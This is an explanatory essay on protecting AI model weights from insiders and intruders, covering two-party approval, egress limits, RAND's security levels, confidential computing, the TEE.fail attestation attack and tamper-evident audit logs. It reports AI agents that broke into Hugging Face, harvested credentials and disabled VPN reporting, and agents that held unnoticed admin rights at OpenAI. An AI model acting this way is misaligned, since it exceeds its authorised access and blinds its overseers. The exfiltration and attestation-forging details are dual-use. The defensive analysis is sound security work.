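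The change to Hugging Face's workers looks the most valuable. Workers open files from strangers, so the company had good reason to expect someone to take one over eventually. Credentials that the agents obtained through a worker gave them access to the clusters, the VPN and the code. A worker usually needs a credential to fetch the dataset it is processing, but that credential could cover only that dataset and expire when the job ends.

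## Limits on what administrators can do

Hugging Face could take credentials away from its dataset-processing workers fairly easily, because those programs don't need access to a cluster. Administrators are harder to restrict, because someone has to be able to repair the storage that holds the model weights, and the rights needed for the repair may also be enough to copy the weights.

### Narrow and temporary rights

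Least privilege stops people from misusing access their work doesn't require, but does little about people who do need that access. Operators can easily overestimate how many people need to read model weights, because engineers use the weights constantly but few have to read them. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) therefore recommends a software interface that lets people use the weights without getting a copy. Ordinary users send text and get text back. Researchers who train the model further get one function that runs an input through the model and returns the last layer's output, and another that propagates the error in that output back through the model to the input.

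Such an interface is easy to get wrong. If a function returns a single weight, a program can call it for every weight in turn and rebuild the whole file. RAND also warns against letting engineers score the model with any formula they like, because they could choose formulas whose scores reveal the weights. Many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings need full access to the weights, so an operator that adopts this rule has to replace those tools or run them on isolated computers.

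Just-in-time access limits when an administrator can use an access right. If an engineer needs the weight storage for two hours a month and her access ends after each job, a thief with her account can open the storage during only 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.3%. This works well against a brief intrusion or a forgotten account. But an intruder who stays in her account for a month will probably be there during one of her jobs. An intruder who can request access in her name doesn't have to wait, so protection then depends on whether someone else reviews the request.

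### Two-party authorisation

If every use of a right needs a second person's approval, a thief has to control or deceive two people. Call a person compromised if they are malicious, under threat or no longer in control of their account. If each of n people has an independent chance p of being compromised during a year, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

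With p at 1%, the results are as follows.

| Authorised people | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Requiring a second approval helps a great deal when ten people are authorised but only moderately when 100 are, because a thief needs two of them, and ten people form 45 pairs while 100 form 4,950. An operator that introduces two-party authorisation without shortening the list of authorised people gets only a small part of the benefit.

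Independence is again doubtful, here because colleagues use the same laptops and receive the same phishing emails. Suppose one software flaw has an additional 0.5% chance of compromising all ten people at once. That more than doubles the chance of at least two compromised people, from 0.4% to 0.9%.

The formula also assumes that two compromised people can approve each other's requests. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 99, a thief with one accomplice has about a 1% chance of being assigned that accomplice. The thief could withdraw the request and try again, so the system should report people who repeatedly withdraw and resubmit requests.

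Approvers who approve everything are a bigger problem. If an honest approver lets a bad request through with probability a, and the thief makes one attempt, the chance of a theft is

P(at least two) + a × P(exactly one).

For ten people, the chance that exactly one is compromised is 9.1%. If approvers let through half of all bad requests, the total is 0.4% + 4.6%, or about 5%, roughly twelve times the figure with perfect approvers. If approvers let everything through, the total is 9.6%, the same as with no second person. An operator can estimate a, the share of bad requests that approvers let through, by filing fake requests that a careful approver should refuse and counting how many are approved.

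The review rule also has to cover every way of making a change. xAI had a review rule for Grok's system prompt, and somebody got around it. According to RAND, the usual gaps are a command that forces a change through without review, direct access to the files, and flaws in the review tool. For its fourth security level, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the weights interface takes effect. Otherwise, an intruder who controls two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight, while anyone who might object is asleep.

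### Changes made only through reviewed automation

Most harmful changes are probably accidents, and a second person can miss a typing error as easily as the first. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk about Google's systems, describes an engineer who means to shut down a service in a cluster with no users but types the name of a busy cluster instead. In another example, a mistake in an engineer's quick script for deleting old data affects every machine. Google requires every change to its production systems to be made by automation, checked in advance by software, or made through an audited emergency procedure.

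Under this rule, an engineer who wants to restart a service sends the command to a proxy, a program that stands between her and the service, instead of logging in to the machine. The proxy checks whether she is allowed to run that command and records who asked for it, when and why. If the command is sensitive, the proxy contacts an approval service, which notifies the people who can approve it. If one of them agrees, the proxy runs the command. Proxies also limit how much user data anyone can read or change in a given time.

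Separate safety checks block dangerous commands, such as one to stop a service that is still receiving users' requests. Another limit spreads changes out over time, so that a faulty update breaks only some machines before someone notices.

Google added limits on its administrators in stages because each control left gaps. It first required the system that starts programs to check that colleagues had reviewed the code and settings. This stopped engineers from running any program they liked, but they could still shut a service down or return it to an old version with a known security flaw. Google then added proxies and approvals to prevent both.

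Google's engineers estimated the value of the approach by reviewing a sample of reports on past outages and extrapolating the results. They concluded that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope, and that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting it. The figure deserves some caution because the engineers were promoting the approach and had to judge what would have happened with it in place, and the slides don't give the sample size. The figure also covers only outages, so it doesn't show how much theft the approach prevents.

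They argue that the approach is important at a large company, using the same arithmetic as the table above. A healthy on-call team has 14 people. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is below 1.4%. With 100 services and 1,400 people, that chance is over 75%.

Reviewed automation moves power from the people who run machines to those who can change the automation, the safety checks or the list of approvers. An intruder who gets a change into the automation can make it run everywhere, and the record will show nothing wrong. Czapiński and Wolafka admit that automation makes mistakes too, but argue that a company has to fix each mistake only once, while people join and leave teams all the time. That argument is persuasive for accidents, but to guard against an attacker, the operator also has to treat the automation's code as carefully as the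 weights. Google was still discussing the idea five years later, when Czapiński was the guest on Cloud Security Podcast by Google's *EP200 Zero Touch Prod, Security Rings, and Foundational Services* (2024).

### Break-glass access

These controls are software, so they can fail. If the approval service and the main product are down at the same time, engineers who follow the rules can't repair either. Break-glass access prevents this. It also protects the operator from an administrator who locks everyone else out.

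In Google's version, if the approval service fails, an engineer first contacts the team that runs it or asks to act alone and gives a reason. A request to act alone should normally alert the security staff. If the proxy fails, the engineer can temporarily join the groups with direct access to production, which gives her the same broad rights that Zero Touch Prod was meant to remove.

An attacker may therefore prefer the emergency route and may be able to create the emergency by overloading the approval service. RAND includes less secure alternative means of access in its list of ways weights can be stolen. Its highest security level rules out any backup method for recovering a lost key and puts security above keeping the service running. An operator can combine Google's approach, which suits a service that must not stop, with RAND's, which suits a file that must not leak. Emergency access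 would let administrators restart or disconnect the machines that hold the weights, but not read the weights. An attacker who faked an emergency could then cause an outage, which the operator can recover from.

Czapiński and Wolafka also suggest counting how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, since frequent use makes an intruder harder to notice.

### Egress limits

An administrator who gets past these controls still has to move the weights. A model with one trillion weights at eight bits each fills one terabyte. The time to copy it is its size divided by the connection speed, but a thief may not need the whole file. RAND points out that models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which only some parts of the model process each piece of text, and RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be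 enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
| Every weight at 4 bits | 500 GB | 6.7 minutes | 4.6 days |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits | 125 GB | 1.7 minutes | 1.2 days |

RAND recommends assuming that the useful size of the weights is no more than a tenth of the file size. How low the limit on transfer speed should be depends on how quickly the operator notices intruders. OpenAI's agents had administrator rights over its package registry for almost nine days before staff realised, and Okta did not notice an intruder's downloads for 14 days. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could have copied the four-bit version in either period. To make copying 100 gigabytes take 30 days, the operator would need a limit of about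 310 kilobits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections.

A limit on how fast data can leave a server has to apply to all connections combined. If each connection has its own limit, a thief can split the weights file over ten connections and copy it in a tenth of the time. As an example of a strict limit, RAND describes a server that lets researchers run any code on the weights but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying one terabyte through it would take about 285 years.

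RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with at most 50 such accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to copy the one-terabyte model, but someone who stole all 50 accounts could copy it in 20 months, or the 125-gigabyte version in about ten weeks. The quotas total 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of this model, while RAND's example of a suitable yearly total is 1%. The quotas would equal 1% only for a 60-terabyte model, so an operator should calculate its own limits rather than copy these.

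Some large transfers are also legitimate. If a service sends 1,000 users ten words a second each, at six bytes a word, it sends about five gigabytes a day. For its fourth level, RAND suggests a hardware limit on everything leaving a protected site of 5% of the weights' size per year, which is 50 gigabytes here. The service would use that up in ten days. This helps explain why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others said that they don't work and would badly harm normal use. An operator could send answers through a separate text-only channel with a limit for each user, but someone who controls the serving program could then hide weights in what looks like text.

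When the operator sends a new model to another data centre, the transfer looks like a theft. RAND recommends that several people approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of security. The operator can open a fast connection for that copy only, to a fixed address, and encrypt the file so that only the destination can read it. None of this stops someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the operator needs guards and locked rooms as well as a limit on network traffic.

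### RAND's five security levels

Which of these controls are worth the trouble depends on whom the operator wants to keep out. RAND's report tries to match controls to attackers. It draws on interviews with about 30 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, and lists 38 ways to attack the weights, in nine categories. Most are familiar from the cases above, such as exposed credentials, extra copies in less secure places and vendors with access. Others, such as armed break-ins and military takeovers, are much rarer.

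The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. A control then belongs to the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 vectors were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them.

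Each level includes all the controls of those below it. The table gives the measures that concern access.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main access measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups have access, with a second login check and a log |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers; hardware login keys; a log that nobody can edit |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights; two approvals for sensitive code; no permanent access; caps on the number of people |
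| 4 | Leading states in their routine operations | Separate storage with hardware limits on output; no two people can get in by themselves; delayed code changes |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A fully isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; no spare keys |

Protections against insiders begin at RAND's third level. At the second level, the whole development team may still have access to the weights, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks. The third level allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. The limit is strictest for copying, where theft would be easiest. By the earlier formula, the chance that a group of each size includes at least two compromised people is 26%, 8.9% and 1.7%, respectively.

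Counting only the people on the permission list would defeat the purpose of the caps. The hypothetical operator has 12 authorised readers, well below all three caps, but 92 people have effective access. RAND partly addresses this by also treating changes to any security setting, or to the code that handles the weights, as sensitive actions that need approval.

The levels are a summary of expert opinion, and nobody has tested them as a whole. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but differed on the details of the third. On the upper levels, some thought the third level's controls would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether an operator has to cut the number of people who have access down to the low tens. RAND says nobody could reach the fifth level in 2024, and that doing so would probably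 take help from national security agencies.

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the kind of know-how at issue in the Ding case. They kept the five classes of attacker, defined five matching levels for insights and listed 44 attack vectors. The insight levels supplement the weight levels, but a company can choose a high level for one and a low level for the other. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, so someone who steals recent methods may save years of work.

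Egress limits are nearly useless here because, even at 400 kilobytes an hour, a two-kilobyte page of notes gets out in 18 seconds. The experts in this study rated human routes such as recruitment and careless talk as highly feasible for every class of attacker. The upper levels therefore restrict researchers' lives, including their travel and communication. Many researchers would presumably rather work elsewhere, which makes these levels even harder to reach than the corresponding ones for weights.

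### What companies promise and report

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is specific enough to compare with RAND's levels. The name of Anthropic's standard, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with RAND's third level. Anthropic introduced the standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before deciding whether the model needed it.

An Anthropic employee who wants access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires automatically. These controls closely follow RAND's third level. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some code changes, though it uses its own AI model, Claude, to help review routine changes. That may reduce the number of requests people approve without reading, but an attacker could try to write a change that Claude misjudges. Security staff make up 5.2%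 of the company's workforce, just above RAND's minimum of 5%.

Anthropic describes its egress limits as preliminary and gives no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long stealing the model weights would take. It expects to lower the limits until copying the weights unnoticed is very difficult, and says it may eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

ASL-3 differs most from RAND in its treatment of insiders. It covers employees in general, but a footnote excludes "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have continuing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, not skill. At the invented operator, it would exclude the 12 authorised readers and probably the 25 cluster administrators. Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month it activated the standard. Until then,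 the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

The exclusion means that Anthropic doesn't claim to stop these people, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic does nothing about them. Two-party authorisation is mainly useful against someone who already has access. It is also better for a company to admit a gap than to claim protection it can't provide. But Anthropic said it left out the most capable attackers because the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could do. That reason is weak for an employee who might sell the weights to a group with fewer resources.

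Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Under the earlier version, the company was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model crossed a certain capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, centers on a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and provides for outside reviewers. Anthropic says the roadmap's goals may change, but that it will try not to weaken them just because it can't achieve them. It removes some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, but its staff and board can read everything.

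In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi objects that the new policy leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. The objection matters for security too, because outsiders can't hold a company to a goal that it may change and partly conceals.

The lower egress limits are therefore still planned. Anthropic also plans to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, which implies that it had some in 2025. It reports having already implemented the two-party system. OpenAI likewise reports that it introduced restricted storage for its research model's weights and new checks for large transfers after the July 2026 intrusions. Google reports having implemented Zero Touch Prod, which covers production systems in general, but the slides don't mention model weights.

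Anthropic had outside auditors examine the early design of its ASL-3 controls, and they suggested important improvements. It also holds several security certifications that required audits. These checks are meaningful, but a good design can still fail in use. Anthropic also mentions simulated attacks but hasn't published the results. The October 2026 break-in at its business systems probably didn't seriously test the controls on the model weights.

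RAND's fourth level includes a more direct test. The operator places a program next to the weights, and the program repeatedly tries to send a copy of itself to the internet. A team also starts from the server that holds the weights and looks for any way to get data out. An operator could publish how many attempts succeeded and how long it took to notice them without revealing how its defences work.

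## Systems built to keep administrators out

The controls in the previous section make an administrator's access rarer, slower or easier to trace, but most of them still let someone with the right approvals reach the weights. An operator can also try to build a system that gives administrators no way to look. A conference write-up by AI Engineer (2025) illustrates the difference with SSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote machine. Administrators can break a rule against using SSH on a server, but they can't log in that way if the operator has removed it.

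Removing SSH isn't enough, because the model and the prompt are still unencrypted in the machine's memory. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, by the security consultants Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), explains that methods for computing on encrypted data can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Designers therefore let the machine decrypt the data and try to keep everyone out of the part of the machine where it does so, an approach called confidential computing.

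### How confidential inference works

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular) and Anthropic, sets out a reference design for hosted models. To adopt it, the invented operator would first encrypt its weight file and put the key in a key-management service.

A serving machine then starts an enclave, a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates so that even the operating system can't read it. The hardware also switches off debugging tools inside the enclave.

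The next step is attestation. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software it loads, lists the hashes in a statement, and signs the statement with a key built into the hardware. The statement also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. The matching private key never leaves the enclave.

The key-management service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software the operator has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights key with the enclave's public key and sends it to the enclave. An administrator who intercepts the message can't decrypt it. The enclave then decrypts the weights and runs the model.

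The user's device can protect the prompt as well by checking the same kind of statement and encrypting the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The gateway then forwards the prompt without seeing the text. The device still needs to know which hashes to accept, so the operator can publish them in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. If the operator wanted to run a version that secretly copied prompts, it would have to add that version's hash to the log, where it would remain as evidence.

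Attestation proves which software is running but doesn't show that the software is safe. If the approved program writes every prompt to an outside file, attestation will still succeed. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same code and compare the results.

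Accelerators complicate this because they are separate from the main processor. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt data themselves. With others, weights and prompts must travel unencrypted from the enclave to the accelerator, so designers have to block access to that connection in other ways.

### Protecting users and protecting weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of users' data and of model weights as independent goals, and a system may meet only one of them. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research paper on private hosting, distinguishes two risks to users. An operator that runs its own servers can read everything users send. If the operator rents machines instead, the cloud provider may also be able to read the machines' memory.

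An AI company might use an enclave only to hide its weights from the cloud provider, and decrypt users' prompts on an ordinary server before sending them to the enclave. Its own staff could then read the prompts. Another company might prevent its staff from reading prompts but store an unprotected copy of the weights.

One enclave can protect both users' queries and the model's weights. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if the weights are decrypted only inside the enclave, a thief has to break the same protections that guard the queries. This is true of the copies on serving machines, but not of the original that came out of training, unless the operator destroys it after encryption or trains the model in an enclave too.

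### Four designs

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service running Google's Gemini models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) covers early research, not a product. Nitro is the hardware and software under the machines that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents to customers for any purpose, including AI.

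| Design | Who should be unable to look | How staff find faults | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple's staff, at users' requests | Logs and measurements that Apple specified and reviewed beforehand | Hashes of all code, the finished programs and some source code |
| Google | Google's staff, at users' requests | Error messages with the variable text removed | Hashes of programs and a summary of an outside audit |
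| Anthropic and Pattern Labs | Everyone outside the enclave, at weights and prompts | Ordinary tools outside the enclave, no debugging inside it | The design, which calls for all parties to be able to audit the enclave's code |
| AWS Nitro | Amazon's staff, at customers' machines | A fixed set of logged administrative commands | Documentation and an outside review of those commands |

Apple left out remote logins and debugging tools, and its machines run only code that Apple signed beforehand, so an engineer can't add the tools during an outage. Each machine also changes the key to its data disk whenever it restarts, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

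Apple assumes that an attacker may still take over a few machines, perhaps by physically altering them, and tries to stop the attacker from choosing whose data to read. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, and the user's device encrypts each request for only some of the machines. If there were 1,000 machines and each request were encrypted for ten of them, one compromised machine could decrypt about 1% of requests, and the attacker couldn't pick which. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an independent review, calls this idea new to machine learning and notes that it also limits the damage from hardware that leaks data. Outsiders can test Apple's programs on a Mac. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

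Google says nobody can get at user data in its system, even through break-glass access. That is stricter than Zero Touch Prod, which keeps an emergency route.

Anthropic's design puts a small program called a loader between the weights and the rest of the serving software. The loader accepts only programs signed by a build system that requires review by several engineers, so staff can change everything else often without endangering the weights. The first version wouldn't fully keep the cloud provider out, because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing and Anthropic would for now rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the software that isolates customers' machines from one another. The separate server that decrypts each prompt and prepares it for the model also needs its own protection.

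AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's machine. Administrators can use only a limited set of commands, none of which returns customer data. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components never start a connection and only respond to commands, which makes it harder for a tampered component to send data out unnoticed.

Nitro keeps out only Amazon's staff. To exclude their own administrators, AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers to build machine images that support attestation. Renting ordinary Nitro machines would remove Amazon's engineers from the invented operator's access graph but leave the 92 people who can already reach the weights.

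### Finding faults without looking inside

Outside reviewers tested fault-finding in Google's system in more detail than the table shows. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 100 working days on the review by Anderson and colleagues. While the consultants watched over a shared screen, Google deliberately crashed three programs that handle user data, and none produced a memory dump.

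The crash tool still showed developers the programs' error output, which could contain a user's text. Google replied that its logging keeps only the fixed wording that programmers wrote into the source code. For example, an error message about a file the system couldn't read would lose the file's name. This is much safer than the keyword lists that failed in support bundles. Google admitted that the redaction could have bugs but said that automated tests look for them.

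Anderson and colleagues also found settings that allowed remote memory dumps from the program that runs the model. Google said these collect only technical details, not memory contents. The consultants couldn't open the internal systems themselves and had to trust the tools Google showed them, so their review is good evidence about the design but weaker evidence about daily operation.

All these systems make faults harder for engineers to diagnose. If one user's prompt crashes the model, Apple's engineers can see that a crash happened but can't read the prompt. They can try to reproduce the crash with test prompts or ask the user to send the text, but a rare fault may go unexplained for a long time.

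### The physical attacks of 2025

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware that many of these systems use. It was the third such attack within weeks. According to The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail side-channel attack* (2025), the earlier two, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5.

The attacker needs physical access to a server and places a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and basic tools.

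These processors always encrypt the same data at the same place in memory to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them and sometimes work out a key from the pattern. Chuang and colleagues attribute this weakness to Intel trading strength for capacity. Its earlier, stronger method could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version covers up to a terabyte.

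The researchers recovered an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine and signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor. With the Intel key, they could sign a false statement that an ordinary computer was an enclave. They could also present an attestation from an Nvidia accelerator in another computer as their own, which let them run AI programs without protection while still passing the checks.

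The false attestations are worse for an AI operator than the loss of one machine's data. If the operator's key-management service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief could open up a server bought anywhere, extract its attestation key and use it to request the key that decrypts the model weights. The thief would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the service, but a cluster administrator might have both.

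SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks outside what their products promise to stop, and Intel told the researchers that an update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. Excluding physical attacks is fair if the buyer trusts whoever runs the data centre, but people often buy the hardware because they don't want to rely on that trust. TEE.fail therefore matters most to users who want protection from the operator, and to operators who want protection from their cloud provider. It matters less for defence against remote intruders, provided the operator accepts attestations only from its own machines.

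Chuang and colleagues mention some services that have begun to check this, either by verifying that a processor is in a known data centre or by accepting only processors on a list. They still expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, a 2023 software attack on AMD's protection, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used a weak check on their built-in software, which could let someone load a malicious version.

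In 2026 companies are nonetheless using this hardware more widely. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some requests will run on Google's cloud, on Nvidia accelerators and Intel processors. Apple previously used only its own chips, so this moves it towards the kind of hardware that TEE.fail broke. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent makers, so a stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough to pass both checks. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

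RAND's two highest security levels call for enclaves with protection against physical attacks. On this evidence, standard server processors don't provide this protection by themselves, so an operator aiming for those levels would have to add guards, tamper detection and strict records of its machines.

### Whoever approves the software

Someone still has to decide which software may receive the keys, and that person could approve a program that leaks data. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google's design protects users well from a rogue administrator, but that user data could be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google builds the chips and controls the system that issues permissions, so it could authorise a modified program.

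Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone allowed to edit the key-management service's rules can technically decrypt the model's weights, even if the rules are correct.

The gain would still be large at the invented operator. The 25 cluster administrators could start programs, but the service would not give those programs the key. If only six of the 40 engineers can change the loader, and only four of the 15 secrets store administrators can edit the key rules, the number of people with effective access falls from 92 to 22. That includes the 12 authorised readers, who can still open the original file. If the operator destroys the unencrypted original, the number falls to ten. If it also requires two people to authorise changes to the loader and the rules, nobody could act alone by a known route.

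The operator must also withdraw approval from old versions of the loader, for the same reason a cluster should refuse old signed releases.

None of this stops the organisation as a whole. A public log helps by making secret changes risky, but how much it helps depends on what the company publishes. Apple releases its programs within 90 days of adding their hashes to the log, so a harmful version could run for up to three months before outside researchers could examine it. At launch, Google's log contained only hashes, which show that a program has changed but not what it does. Google has promised more access for outside experts.

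Anthropic is considering a stronger safeguard, in which outside organisations check the code and run their own key services. An operator that wanted to cheat would then need one of them to cooperate.

### Abuse monitoring and cost

Operators read some conversations to catch people who use their models for crime. If staff can't read any, the monitoring has to happen inside the enclave. Google already runs a filter there that checks each answer against its policies. Anthropic has considered having the loader reject any request that a safety program hasn't signed.

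A filter can stop a single bad request, but investigators often need to connect many harmless-looking requests from one account over several weeks. Google's design deliberately prevents this by having users send anonymous tokens, which let Google limit how often someone uses the service without linking the requests to a person. This suits an assistant that summarises messages on a phone, but I don't think an operator should give up that much oversight of a model with advanced hacking abilities. The operator could instead program the enclave to release flagged conversations to reviewers. If the code were public, users could at least see what triggers a release.

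Neither Google's description nor Anthropic's includes a measured slowdown. Encryption should slow a large model only modestly, because the weights move into the accelerator once and stay there, and each prompt and answer is small. But if each machine handled 5% fewer requests, an operator with 1,000 machines would need about 53 more to serve the same users. With a 20% loss, it would need 250 more.

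The engineering may be a bigger burden than the lost speed. Apple built its own servers and operating system, and it takes high-resolution photographs of each server's components before sealing the server. Few operators could afford that, though a smaller company can rent some of the protection. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, describes a hosted service that aims to hide prompts and responses from whoever runs the underlying machines.

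### Hardware custody of weights

*AI Security Priorities* reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked possible security projects. Confidential computing came fourth in importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" came eighth. The module would be specialised hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse.

TEE.fail recorded data travelling between the processor and separate memory chips. A sealed module that contained the accelerator, its memory and the decryption key, and erased the key if someone opened it, would leave a thief no exposed connection to record. Administrators could install, restart or remove the module without being able to read the weights.

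A large model may need many accelerators, however, so either the module has to be very big or several modules have to exchange data over protected connections. Repairs would also be difficult, since a technician who could open a module to diagnose it could perhaps steal from it, so the operator might have to discard broken modules. The manufacturer would become the party to trust, because whoever designs a chip can build in a way to get data out.

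The ranking reflects expert judgement about importance, not a test of a working device. Irregular helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking and, under its earlier name, wrote the confidential inference design with Anthropic. RAND had independent reviewers check for such conflicts of interest. Operators can't wait for the module in any case, and even once it existed they would still need to take the cheaper steps of deleting spare copies of the weights and restricting who can edit the key rules.

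## Audit logs and outside checks

An operator that limits who can edit its key rules still needs to know when somebody edits them. Its audit log can show this if it records the right details and somebody reads the right entries. Okta had a record of its intruder's downloads but spent 14 days looking at the wrong part of it. Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have explained how it lost its signing key. Outsiders can't read an operator's log, so they depend on auditors, regulators or the operator's own statements.

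### What a useful record contains

Suppose an engineer at the fictional operator opens the weight storage to find out why it keeps returning errors. A useful log entry would look like this.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Person or program | Engineer 31, from her work laptop |
| Approval | Engineer 12 agreed at 14:02, for two hours |
| Purpose | Ticket 4471, storage errors |
| Resource | Weight storage, second group of disks |
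| Action | Read |
| Amount of data | 0.3 gigabytes |
| Time | 14:10 to 14:26 |

Investigators need logs to show how much data was read, because checking a few damaged blocks and copying a whole 140-gigabyte model are both "reads". They also need the purpose and approval for the access, because a thief using an engineer's account would perform much the same actions as the engineer. Clocks must be accurate too. If one system's clock is ten minutes slow, an intruder may appear to have used a key before stealing it.

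The audit log has to cover reads as well as changes. Some cloud services record changes to settings by default but don't record reads of stored files, because reads are so frequent. Copying a file involves reading it, so an operator that kept this default could have no record of someone stealing its model weights.

Shared accounts make a log nearly useless for finding out who did something. If 40 engineers use one account, any of them could be responsible for a given entry. Sharing also hides unusual behaviour. The engineer in the registry example stood out because her 140-gigabyte download was 70 times her usual two. If 40 such engineers shared an account, their normal total would be 80 gigabytes a day, and the same theft would less than triple it.

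When a program acts for a person, the log entry should record both. This matters most for an AI agent with administrator rights. If 500 employees can file repair requests and the log records only the agent, investigators can't tell whose request led the agent to open the storage that holds the model's weights.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

An intruder with administrator rights may try to change the entries that describe the intrusion. A hash chain doesn't prevent this, but it makes the change visible. For each new entry, the log program calculates a hash, or fingerprint, from the entry and the previous hash together:

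hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Each hash depends on all the entries before it. A toy version of the calculation starts with a hash of 10. For each entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of gigabytes read, and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | True record | Fingerprint | Altered record | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 GB | 72 | 2 GB | 72 |
| 2 | 140 GB | 44 | 1 GB | 05 |
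| 3 | 3 GB | 11 | 3 GB | 38 |

Changing 140 gigabytes to 1 also changes the last fingerprint from 11 to 38, even though the third entry stays the same. False entries are easy to hide in the toy version, because 40 gigabytes gives the same fingerprint as the true 140. A real hashing method such as SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness.

An intruder who controls the log server can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't alter it, perhaps with another company. If the server sends out a copy every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour's entries without leaving a mismatch. The operator also needs a second copy of the entries, because the hashes can be used to detect a change but not to recover the original entry.

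A chain doesn't help with events that never reached the log. One Kubernetes permission lets its holder bypass the audit log, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face turned off reporting in the VPN program they used. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with monitoring data among the attacks that operators of AI applications should expect. An operator can catch cruder tampering by raising an alarm when a machine that normally sends log entries stops sending them.

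### Who runs the log

If the invented operator's 25 cluster administrators also run the log server, any one of them can copy the weights and then delete the evidence. A hash chain would reveal the deletion, but the operator might not learn what the missing entries contained. If a separate team runs the server, and the cluster can add entries but not change them, an administrator who wants to hide a theft needs an accomplice on that team.

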